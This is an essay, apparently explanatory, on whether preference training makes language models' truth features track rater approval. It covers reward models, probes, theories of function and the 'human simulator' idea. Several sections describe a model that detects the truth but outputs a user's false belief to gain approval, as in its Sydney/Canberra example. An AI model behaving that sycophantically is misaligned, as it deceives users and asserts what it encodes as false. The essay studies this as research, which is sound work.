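# Does preference training turn a language model's truth features into features that track rater approval?

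## Preference training, truth features and what it means to have a function

After a language model learns to predict text in pretraining, developers use preference training to adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. The raters are people, or other models used in their place. By the end of pretraining, many models have truth features, which are patterns of internal activity that differ between true and false statements. Calling them truth features does not imply that they represent truth. Raters approve what they believe, which is not always true, so preference training raises the question of what function a truth feature has afterwards. The training may have given the feature the function of tracking what raters accept, or the function of tracking truth. It may also have left the feature's function unchanged and changed only how the rest of the network uses it.

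Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks it to confirm this. The capital is Canberra, and the model has a feature that is active on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and inactive on the same sentence with "Sydney" instead. The developers sample two answers from the model, one that corrects the user and one that agrees, and show both to a rater. The rater also believes the capital is Sydney and prefers the answer that agrees. Training then makes answers like that one slightly more likely.

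### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) outlines the process. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer using the tokens before them. It computes the probabilities from the last vector. Given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its final word, the network should put a high probability on "way". If it does not, its weights are adjusted by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. The vectors passing through the layers are the "activity" in which researchers look for features.

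The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format.

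The preference stage proper has two steps, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version from which later recipes descend. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The company then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, to predict which answer of a pair the contractors would choose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*, the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ is

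$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training lowers the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all comparisons, which pushes each chosen answer's score above that of its rejected partner. Suppose seven raters in ten choose the false Sydney answer. The best-fitting scores then place it ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the correct answer. This difference is the reward tilt, the amount by which the reward model scores agreement with a user's false belief above correction of it. The formula depends only on differences between scores and has no term for whether an answer is true.

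In the last step the developers train the language model to raise its score. Scores from a reward model are a rough guide, and a model that chases them without limit drifts into answers that score well and read badly, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

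Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Lambert's notation, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) invert β in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, so a larger value moves the model further away. They use the base model as the reference, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used the model that had already been trained on example answers.

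The objective has an exact solution if one ignores the limits of real networks. The ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model corrects the user 90 per cent of the time and agrees 10 per cent of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 0.85 higher than the reward for correcting. Agreement rises to about 21 per cent with β at 1, and to about 77 per cent with β at 0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the shift in any behaviour depends on its covariance with the exponentiated reward under the base model.

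This objective contains answers, their scores and their probabilities, but no term for what happens inside the network. Two networks that give the same answers with the same probabilities do equally well on it, even if their features differ.

### Where the signal comes from in 2026

Few developers now rely on human comparisons alone. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes post-training as a sequence of many stages that use several kinds of signal. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model chooses between two answers according to a written principle, and its choices replace human ones. Rubrics are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, often written by one language model and applied by another. One recipe for science questions calls for seven to twenty weighted items, written with a reference answer as a guide. For mathematics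 and code, developers use checkable rewards, based on whether the answer matches the key or the program passes its tests.

The order and proportions vary. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs, then a short run on checkable problems with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 had a long run on checkable reasoning problems, and a final stage that combined these with preference reward models. Several recent systems, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were made by training specialist models and then distilling them into one. The makers of the leading models have not released full details, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the training signal comes from anyone's approval.

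The Sydney case depends on which kinds of reward are used in training. If an answer key lists "Canberra", an answer that agrees with the user earns no reward. The same is true of a rubric with a reference answer, provided that its writer knew the capital. A model acting as rater will probably get this easy question right, though it may also lean towards agreement if it has itself gone through preference training. Shapira and colleagues argue that a checker that favours false answers is misspecified, whereas a learned reward that favours them may accurately reflect what the raters preferred. The mistaken rater therefore represents only the part of present-day training where reward is based on approval alone.

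### Finding a truth feature and testing what it does

To find a truth feature, researchers fit a probe, a simple classifier of the network's internal activity. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models several sets of statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of them false. They recorded the activity over the full stop at the end of each statement and averaged it separately for true and false statements. The difference between the two averages is a direction, θ, and a new statement with activity *x* gets the score σ(θ·*x*). In the case above, such a probe should give "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a high score and the Sydney sentence a low one.

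A direction found in this way might reflect something other than truth, such as how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark checked for this using negated statements about cities, for which truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest LLaMA-2 model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes they fitted only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sets. By contrast, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the larger models.

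Accuracy of this kind shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a network that other researchers had trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activity might have held only a record of the moves. The probes might have learnt the rules in their own training and used them to work out the board, in which case only the probes would represent it.

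The remedy is to change the activity and watch the output. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of truth directions, describes the two basic versions, in which a model answers "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Adding the truth direction while the model processes a false statement should turn "No" into "Yes", and removing it while the model processes a true one should turn "Yes" into "No". In the Othello network, editing the activity for a square changed the moves the network predicted.

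Marks and Tegmark measured such effects on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from the difference of averages scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. A probe can therefore classify statements well even when its direction differs from whatever the network uses.

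Sometimes a direction that separates true from false has no detectable effect on the model's answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe that told true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the true answer, removing the probe's direction from the model's activity never restored it, while removing the direction of the false word restored it in 11. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar but milder. One general direction could be used to decode truth across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but pushing activity along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing along domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers. Anyone who asks what preference training did to "the" truth feature therefore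 has to say which direction they mean, and the one that decodes truth most widely may be the wrong choice.

The Sydney case is a favourable one for truth directions because it only requires recalling a single fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that these directions are reliable mainly for recall, break down where the model has to compute intermediate results, and change with the layer and the prompt's instructions. However, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that although the directions play some causal part in the model's inferences, surrounding sentences often shift a probe's output even when they have no bearing on the truth of the statement. A user's confident remark about Sydney could therefore lower the reading for "Canberra" even in a model that no rater has ever scored.

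Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear what a feature is supposed to track. Marks and Tegmark note that they could not separate truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed" because their statements were simple and uncontroversial. For example, the statement that Canberra is Australia's capital is true and also appears in most texts on the subject. A direction that tracked common assertion would give the same readings, and pushing activity along it would flip the same answers. Interventions establish that the network uses a feature, but identifying what the feature is supposed to track requires some further fact about it, possibly its history.

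### Functions from history

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Historical accounts of function explain this difference by how hearts were selected. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with similar hearts, and the noise contributed nothing to this. On such an account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. Philosophers of representation find this idea attractive because it allows for failure. If a feature has the function of tracking truth, its activity over a false sentence is an error, whereas the same activity in a feature that merely correlates with truth only weakens the correlation.

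The philosopher Elliott Sober made the idea more precise in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) by distinguishing selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. He illustrates this with a toy that holds balls of several sizes and a series of partitions with ever smaller holes. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects for small size, because the balls get through on account of their size and would still do so if they were painted red.

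Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection for the purpose of assigning functions. Arrangements of weights that lower the error persist, much as traits that raise fitness do, and an arrangement's role in lowering the error determines its function. They concede that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of improvement, but they argue that this doesn't matter because both processes supply a goal and a standard of normal performance. Training also differs from natural selection in that it alters a single network rather than sorting among many organisms, so saying that training "kept" a feature can only mean that the updates left in place, or strengthened, the weights that produce it. On other theories of function, this history matters less, or a different part of it matters.

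Even when people agree on a feature's training history, it may be hard to say which property the feature has the function of tracking. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit, which a bank has trained on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors gave. It gives an applicant a score of 550, and she wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her credit-worthiness. The training history fits that reading, but it fits equally well if 550 is a forecast of what an assessor would have written. The two readings give the same number wherever the assessors were right, and the network never had to distinguish between them in training.

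Preference training has the same structure. Most raters know many capitals, so over a large set of comparisons the winning answers will more often be true than false. This is selection of true answers, but it doesn't establish which property they were selected for.

### What re-functioning requires

Re-functioning is a change in a feature's function that later training brings about. The claim that preference training re-functions truth features, so that they come to track approval, is really three claims:

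1. The reward selects for approval rather than for truth.
2. This selection acts on the truth feature itself, and not only on its readout, meaning the later processing that turns the feature's activity into an answer.
3. The function that the new selection confers replaces the old one.

Any of these can be false while the others are true.

Sober's test for which property the reward selects for is to vary one and hold the other fixed. The preferred answer changes if the rater comes to believe that the capital is Canberra rather than Sydney, but not if the capital moves and the rater's belief stays the same. That favours approval as the property selected for. But actual raters' beliefs are not independent of the facts in this way. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to take truthfulness into account, though they put helpfulness first during training and gave truthfulness priority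 only in the final evaluation. On tasks where the answer had to come from the prompt, the resulting models made up information 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. A reward that selected for approval by mostly competent raters would have produced this gain too, so it is weaker evidence of selection for truth than it looks. Answer keys are a stronger reason to doubt that training selects for approval, because no rater's belief comes between the answer and the score.

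Even if the reward selects for approval, training could produce the Sydney answer in two ways. The feature could change so that it becomes active on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" whenever the user has said so. Or the feature could stay inactive on Sydney and active on Canberra, while later layers learn to give the user's stated belief more weight than the feature. Both would produce the same answers and scores, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Neither does the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it measures the distance between probabilities of answers, not between internal states. Gradient descent computes updates for the weights upstream of the feature as well as those downstream, so nothing in the procedure prevents the feature from changing. Finding out whether it does change requires applying the same probes and interventions before and after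 preference training.

Even if the measurements showed that preference training had changed a truth feature, the claim that it had replaced the feature's function would remain open, because things can gain a function without losing one. Feathers that came to serve flight still keep a bird warm. A truth feature that pretraining built and preference training reshaped might have both functions or only the more recent one, depending on how a theory of function weighs recent selection against older selection. Probe readings cannot settle this. If the feature becomes active over the Sydney sentence, that activity is an error for a feature whose function is to track truth, but a success for one whose function is to track what the rater will accept.

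## Two arguments that preference training gives features a new function

There are two opposed arguments that preference training gives a truth feature a new function. According to the approval argument, that function is to track what raters believe. According to the truth argument, it is to track truth, and pretraining could not have given the feature this function because it rewards only probable text. Both arguments rely on the historical idea of function. Their supporters disagree about what the reward selects for, even if they agree on every step of the training procedure.

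### The approval argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward for an answer depends on whether the rater believes it.
2. Once the rater's belief is fixed, the truth of the answer makes no further difference to the reward.
3. Preference training keeps or strengthens a feature because of what the feature contributes to reward.
4. A feature's function is the contribution that explains why training kept it.
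5. From 1, 2 and 3: preference training keeps a truth feature only because it helps the model predict what raters believe.
6. From 4 and 5: after preference training, the function of the truth feature is to track what raters believe.

The second premise can be put in terms of probability. Let *T* stand for whether an answer is true, *B* for whether the rater believes it and *R* for the reward. The premise is then

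$$P(R \mid B, T) = P(R \mid B).$$

In such a case, statisticians say that *B* screens off *T* from *R*. Truth and reward are usually still correlated across all the answers, because raters believe many true things. But if we sort the answers by whether the rater believed them, true and false answers within each group earn reward equally often. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia rates that answer just as they would if it were true.

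This premise holds even for careful raters. If a rater looks up the capital before choosing, the reward depends more closely on the facts, but only because the search changes what the rater believes. The premise fails for checkable rewards, where the facts affect the score without passing through a rater's belief. The first premise is a simplification, since raters also respond to tone, length and usefulness, but none of these gives truth a separate influence on the reward.

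### The human simulator

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and its nearest source is about a different problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a security system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor receives the start of a camera's video and a planned series of actions, and it predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it has to work out what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera. The developers then train an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter can use the predictor's internal computation, and its training answers come from people who have seen the video and the list of actions.

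Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into terms that people use. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and gives the matching description. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed and works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video and the actions. If a thief leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

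The two reporters give the same answers wherever the training labels are correct. Christiano and colleagues point out that any labelling mistake favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct answer. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters do equally well in training, and it is not obvious which one gradient descent would produce.

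This supports the approval argument's claim about what the reward favours, but not its conclusion about features. The human simulator is a reporter, trained on human labels specifically to answer questions. The report assumes that the rest of the network has the correct information all along, and it counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the model has the information to answer correctly. Applying the example to truth features requires the further claim that rewarding the final answers also changes the function of features the network formed earlier for another purpose.

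### What a hundred errors can select for

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the selection for belief would be. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and raters hold the false belief on 100 of them. An answer earns one reward if the rater believes it. A model that always reports the truth earns 900 rewards, and a model that always reports the rater's belief earns 1,000. The two models give the same answer on 900 questions, so all the selection between them comes from the 100 that raters get wrong.

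The rarity of these errors matters less in theory than in practice. In the exact solution to the training objective, the model adjusts its answers to each prompt separately, so on each of the 100 questions it would shift towards the false answer as far as it would if raters were wrong about every question. A real network, however, uses the same weights for all 1,000 questions. An update that made a truth feature less accurate in general would lower reward on the other 900, so the change that would raise reward most is a narrow one that affects only the questions raters get wrong.

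To make such a change, the model must be able to tell which questions those are. A user who states the mistaken belief in the prompt gives it a clear clue, at least if the raters share that belief. A popular misconception is also recognizable, because it probably appears in the large body of human writing the model was trained on. But suppose the errors are slips that can't be predicted from the prompt. Then, as far as the model can tell, the rater has a one in ten chance of being wrong on every question. The true answer earns an average reward of 0.9, and the false answer earns 0.1. The true answer is now the best available guess at what the rater believes, so training no longer pushes the model away from it.

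Moderately reliable clues also make no difference. The table compares a model that always reports the truth with one that makes the best possible guess at the rater's belief. Raters make 100 errors in every row, and only the information in the prompts changes.

| How the 100 errors are spread | Rewards for truth | Rewards for best guess at belief |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt always reveals the error | 900 | 1,000 |
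| 90 errors fall on 120 recognisable questions | 900 | 960 |
| 80 errors fall on 200 recognisable questions | 900 | 900 |
| The prompt never gives a clue | 900 | 900 |

In the second row, raters are wrong on three-quarters of the recognisable questions, so the model gets more approval by giving the false answer to all of those. In the third row, they are wrong on 40 per cent of the recognisable questions. That is 16 times their error rate on the rest, but they are still right more often than wrong, so the true answer gets more approval. When a question has two possible answers, a false one gets more approval only if the chance that the rater believes it, given everything the model can detect in the prompt, is above one half. When there are more than two, the false answer only has to be the one the rater is most likely to believe.

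A reward model has the same threshold. If a fraction *q* of raters choose the false answer, the reward tilt is ln(*q*/(1−*q*)), which is positive only when *q* is above one half. If one rater in ten errs at random, the tilt is −2.2, which strongly favours the true answer. The reward model averages out errors that it can't predict, and the language model then trains on the averaged scores.

This limit is easy to miss in the diamond example because the human simulator receives the same video and actions as the person it simulates, so it can reproduce any mistake that follows from them. A chatbot in preference training receives the prompt but no information about who will rate the answer or how tired that person is. The claim that any mistake favours the human simulator therefore holds for mistakes that the reporter can predict, and applies to preference training only as far as raters' mistakes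 follow a pattern.

None of this undermines the screening-off premise, which holds whether errors are random or predictable. A supporter of the approval argument can still say that training kept the feature because it predicted belief, and that tracking truth was simply a good way to predict belief. But the conclusion then rests only on belief being closer to the reward than truth is. The rater's click on a button is closer still, so the argument needs a theory of content to explain why the feature's function should be to track belief rather than the click.

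In a LessWrong discussion, *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, one contributor raises a separate objection to the third premise, disputing the inference that a flawed reward will produce a model that exploits the flaw. The contributor is discussing proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the last stage of preference training. In PPO, rewards reinforce certain computations in the part of the network that estimates future reward, and these shape the computations that choose the output. The contributor therefore finds it far from obvious that the reward must judge honesty perfectly in every situation for training to produce a model that reports honestly.

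The objection has some force because the arithmetic above compares finished policies and leaves out how a network would get from one to another. A reward can strengthen a false answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer during training. A model that always said "Canberra" would never learn that "Sydney" scored better. But models do sometimes agree with a user's error before preference training, and the reward can strengthen those answers. The objection shows that 100 extra rewards do not guarantee a belief-tracking model, but it does not show how often one would emerge.

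### The truth argument

The truth argument comes from philosophers who ask whether a language model's internal states can be about anything other than text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from an old puzzle about symbolic AI. A system with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could look up every symbol but would find only more symbols, so it seems it could never learn what any of them stands for. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors instead of symbols.

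Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can represent something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of learning or selection that sets a standard by which it can be right or wrong. They think language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. In the same way, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk and think about it, because they learnt of it from others.

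Preference training is relevant to the historical condition. Pretraining gives a model what they call the proximate function of predicting the next token, and success at this depends only on text. Preference training can add an "ultimate" function whose success depends on the world. Some prompts are factual questions with one true answer, and the norms raters use to rank answers typically include honesty or truthfulness. The learning process is then "partly driven by the degree to which the generated outputs match reality". If the finished model asserts something false, it fails at one of its functions and so misrepresents the world.

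For ordinary facts such as the names of capitals, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider preference training the most straightforward source of world-involving functions. They also allow, more tentatively, that a model can acquire such functions without it, for example from worked examples in a prompt or from pretraining on the moves of a board game. They don't claim that models know what their words mean or have any conception of truth.

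The 2023 text assigns this function to the model as a whole, so it doesn't establish the function of any one feature. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), applies the historical condition to internal states, so a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying the relevant information. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this condition to fine-tuning, arguing that internal states which help a model produce true answers persist through further training because they carry information that matters to success. Truth features are obvious candidates for such states.

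The same post contains a concession that weakens the case for truth in particular. A model's training is so unlike a human life that its internal states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept, and may track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control. One such content could be "what a typical rater would accept", which coincides with truth on most questions but not all. The theory could therefore accommodate the approval argument's conclusion, depending on what training selected for.

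### Williams on what each stage of training rewards

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, contrasts the two stages in more detail. He uses a different theory of representation, in which an internal structure represents an external one partly because the relations within the first mirror those within the second. Such mirroring is easy to find and often accidental, so it counts only if the system uses it and it helps explain why the system succeeds at its task. Applying this theory to a language model therefore requires knowing what the model's task is.

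His example shows why this is difficult. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict how people continue the sentence, because most people still write "Warsaw". The model's behaviour fits both descriptions, so it can't settle which one is correct.

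To solve this, Williams looks at the process that stabilised the behaviour. In pretraining, true continuations are often probable, but the updates depend on probability. If the most likely continuation were false, nothing in the procedure would discourage the network from producing it. In preference training, however, raters judge what the answers mean, often by criteria such as honesty. He argues that this training tends to select against inappropriate answers, including false ones, "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". Preference training can thus give a model the task of giving true answers, whereas pretraining alone gives it the task of producing probable text.

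He concludes that there is additional reason to expect the later model to develop internal structures whose function is to correspond to the facts, since giving answers that respect the facts is one of its key tasks. Whether it has such structures is an empirical question.

### Rejected for being false, or for being thought false

The approval argument challenges the use of "in virtue of". Suppose preference training takes place while few people know the news about Kraków. The raters still believe that Warsaw is the capital, so they approve "Warsaw", which is now false, and reject "Kraków", which is true. Williams's test for pretraining was whether the procedure would register a probable continuation that was false. The parallel test for preference training is whether the procedure would register a false answer that raters believed, and it would not. By Williams's own standard, then, preference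 training seems to select against answers that raters think are false.

A defender of the truth argument can reply that an answer's falsity may cause raters to reject it by affecting what they believe. A competent rater rejects "Sydney" partly because Sydney is not the capital. If it were, the rater would have learnt that at school and approved the answer. Falsity that acts through a rater's belief is still a cause of the rejection, and on 900 of the 1,000 questions the facts explain the raters' beliefs in this way.

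This reply is sound on its own terms, but it weakens the contrast with pretraining. People write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" largely because Canberra is the capital. Facts shape what people believe and therefore what they write, which determines the tokens that pretraining rewards. If preference training can select for truth through raters' beliefs, pretraining should be able to do so through writers' beliefs. Pretraining would then already have given the feature a truth function, and preference training would not add a new one. If selection through beliefs doesn't count as selection for truth, neither stage selects for truth. Either way, the claim that preference training supplies a truth function for the first time needs some further difference between raters and writers.

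Such a difference exists, though it may not be the one the argument needs. A rater can give equal approval to "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney", because both answers convey the same correct information. In pretraining, the network gets credit for predicting the exact words that came next, and a true sentence in different words may count as an error. Preference training therefore does select partly for what an answer means. But whether an answer agrees with the rater's beliefs also depends on what it means. Williams's contrast supports the claim that preference training selects for meanings rather than word sequences, but a further argument is needed to show that it selects for true meanings.

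Coelho Mollo and Millière can appeal to the norm of truthfulness that raters receive. Raters are told to approve true answers rather than answers they find believable. By that standard, a rater who approves "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków has made a mistake, even though they followed the instructions in good faith. If a model's function came from its developers' purpose in training it, this norm would settle the question in favour of truth.

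It is less clear that a purpose of this kind gives a function to an internal feature. The instructions affect the model only through raters' choices. Suppose two companies use the same prompts and obtain identical rankings, but one tells its raters to prefer true answers and the other tells them to prefer answers they find convincing. With the same starting weights and the same random choices during training, the two networks would be identical. A supporter of the norm-based argument would have to say that their truth features nevertheless have different functions. That view is possible, since two otherwise identical tools can have different purposes, but it bases the function on the developers' aims. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to which states persist through training and why, and the two networks have the same history in that respect.

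In their 2023 paper, they anticipate the objection that models trained this way still say many false things. They write in a footnote that accuracy is irrelevant as long as the representational function is there. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't present, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The animals' internal state still represents predators, even though it is often wrong.

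The comparison with prey animals' false alarms helps with some rater errors, but not with predictable mistakes that raters share. The alarm state survived because of the times when a predator was there, despite the false alarms. But a model that repeats a shared, predictable mistake is rewarded for it, so its false answers are part of the reason the disposition survived. On the 1,000 questions, a belief-tracking model earns 900 rewards for answers that are both true and believed, and 100 for answers that are believed but false. Belief therefore accounts for all 1,000 rewards, and truth for only 900. If the 100 errors had been unpredictable, the model would have kept giving true answers and this difference would not exist.

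### Can an answer be false if no feature tracks truth?

The truth argument is appealing partly because a chatbot that outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has produced a false sentence, and this may seem to require an internal state whose function is to get such things right. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to doubt that such a state is required. He distinguishes theories of how mental states get their meaning from theories of how words get theirs. Most philosophers who defend the meaningfulness of chatbots' outputs, including Coelho Mollo and Millière, apply theories of mental meaning. Grindrod argues that it isn't plausible to treat language models as sources of mental meaning, but that their words are still meaningful because they depend on an existing language.

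He illustrates this with two theories of linguistic meaning. In the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, some members of a community sustain the practice of using a name for a particular thing, and others can use the name by relying on them. On Evans's account, a language model can use a name meaningfully but can't be one of those who sustain the practice. The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains the meanings of words by their history and function.

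If Grindrod is right, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false when a chatbot produces it because of what the English words mean. It would be just as false if the model had only features for tracking text, or only features for tracking raters. The standard of correctness for an output therefore tells us little about the function of the features that produced it. Even if training aims at truthful outputs, we shouldn't infer from that alone that any feature has the function of tracking truth, though preference training might still give features that function. The same limit applies to the approval argument, because even if raters' beliefs determined every reward, it would not follow from this alone that any feature represented those beliefs.

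### When raters are mostly right

Having raters who are right 90 per cent of the time does not support the truth argument. On 900 of 1,000 questions, the true answer is also the one the raters believe, so those questions cannot show whether the reward selects for truth or belief. Removing the remaining errors does not help, because with perfect raters a model that reported the raters' beliefs and a model that reported the truth would each earn 1,000 rewards. Better raters reduce the harm that a belief-tracking model would do during training, but they also remove the cases that might have distinguished the two models.

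Christiano and colleagues run into this problem when they try to repair the diamond example. In one proposal, a person operates the security system and tries to fool the observers. The operator, who planned the trick, also provides the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer now gives the wrong answer, so the labels favour the direct translator. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed observer, who checks every vulnerability a human could think of, would do just as well in training as the direct translator. It would still fail when the system used a trick that no human understood.

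The equivalent in preference training is to hire experts or give raters time to check, which makes answers more accurate on the questions that the experts understand. But when two ways of answering earn the same reward, which one develops depends on something else, such as what the network can already do. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate the predictor's existing understanding. A pretrained language model likewise has truth features to draw on. However, it has also learnt from text by people with many different beliefs, and may be nearly as well equipped to predict what a given person would say. If both kinds of feature are available from the start, there is less reason to expect the model to answer from its truth features.

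When raters are mostly right, the main weakness of the approval argument is that a feature can help to predict belief by tracking truth. This holds even if the argument's fifth step is correct and training keeps a truth feature only because it helps to predict belief. Williams describes a case of this kind in pretraining, where a model has to continue a text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. The model might begin with an accurate representation of which city is the capital of which country, and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Its overall task is to produce probable text, but one of its components has the function of matching the facts.

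A model trained to please raters could work in the same way. It could use its truth feature to identify "Canberra" as the correct answer, detect that the user and probably the rater believe otherwise, and output "Sydney". Its overall task would be to match belief, and it would receive all 1,000 rewards. The truth feature would contribute to all of them by tracking truth, including the 100 for false answers, where the model has to identify which answer to avoid. In such a network the screening-off premise is true, but the conclusion that the feature's function is to track belief is false.

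The gap between a model's task and a component's function also affects the truth argument. A model whose task was to give true answers might still rely on a feature for what people commonly say or believe, if that were a good enough guide. Williams makes the general point that identifying a whole system's task does not settle which correspondence the system uses to perform it. He suggests that researchers alter the geometry of a model's internal states to fit either the real world or the statistics of text more closely, and compare the effects on performance. The two differ for some capitals. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

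Williams also shows that the reading of such results depends on what task the model is assumed to have. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed the internal states of two language models away from the correct coordinates of cities, and found that the models became much worse at naming the country a city was in. They scored the answers against the facts. But neither model had gone through preference training, so on Williams's account the answers should have been scored by how probable they were as text. For a preference-trained model, he would score answers by their truth, while a supporter of the approval argument would score them by agreement with raters. The two measures give the same score on questions where raters are right, so even a successful intervention on those questions would not help settle the dispute.

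## Two arguments that no truth function is lost

According to both the approval argument and the truth argument, preference training gives truth features a new function. Two other views imply that it does not take a truth function away. On the preservation view, a truth feature already has the function of tracking truth when preference training begins, and it keeps that function while later layers learn to use the feature differently. On the other view, the feature never had a truth function, because pretraining shaped it only to predict what people write.

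### The preservation argument

The preservation argument is reconstructed from published works on lie detection and hidden knowledge, which do not discuss functions. For example, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call a model dishonest when its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it, using "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information in the weights. The preservation argument adds that preference training can produce such contradictions without changing what the model encodes, and that the encoding originally had the function of tracking truth.

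The penalty for moving away from the reference model is one reason to expect that no truth function is lost. It can protect a feature only indirectly, if many answers depend on that feature.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives the false answer 10 per cent of the time. On 100 of them the user states a false belief, and the reward tilt towards agreement is 0.85. With β at 1, training does best by raising the rate of false answers to about 21 per cent on those 100 questions, which gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.05 on each. If nothing else changes, the average over all 1,000 questions is 0.005. If training instead made the truth feature less accurate, so that the model gave the false answer about 21 per cent of the time on all 1,000 questions, the average would be ten times as large, at 0.05.

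The objective therefore favours a narrow change, but that change could still alter the feature itself in cases where the user has stated a false belief. Someone who thinks the feature is preserved can reply that, because many answers rely on it, training is more likely to change later layers that respond to the user's claims. This is plausible, but only measurements inside trained models can show whether it is true.

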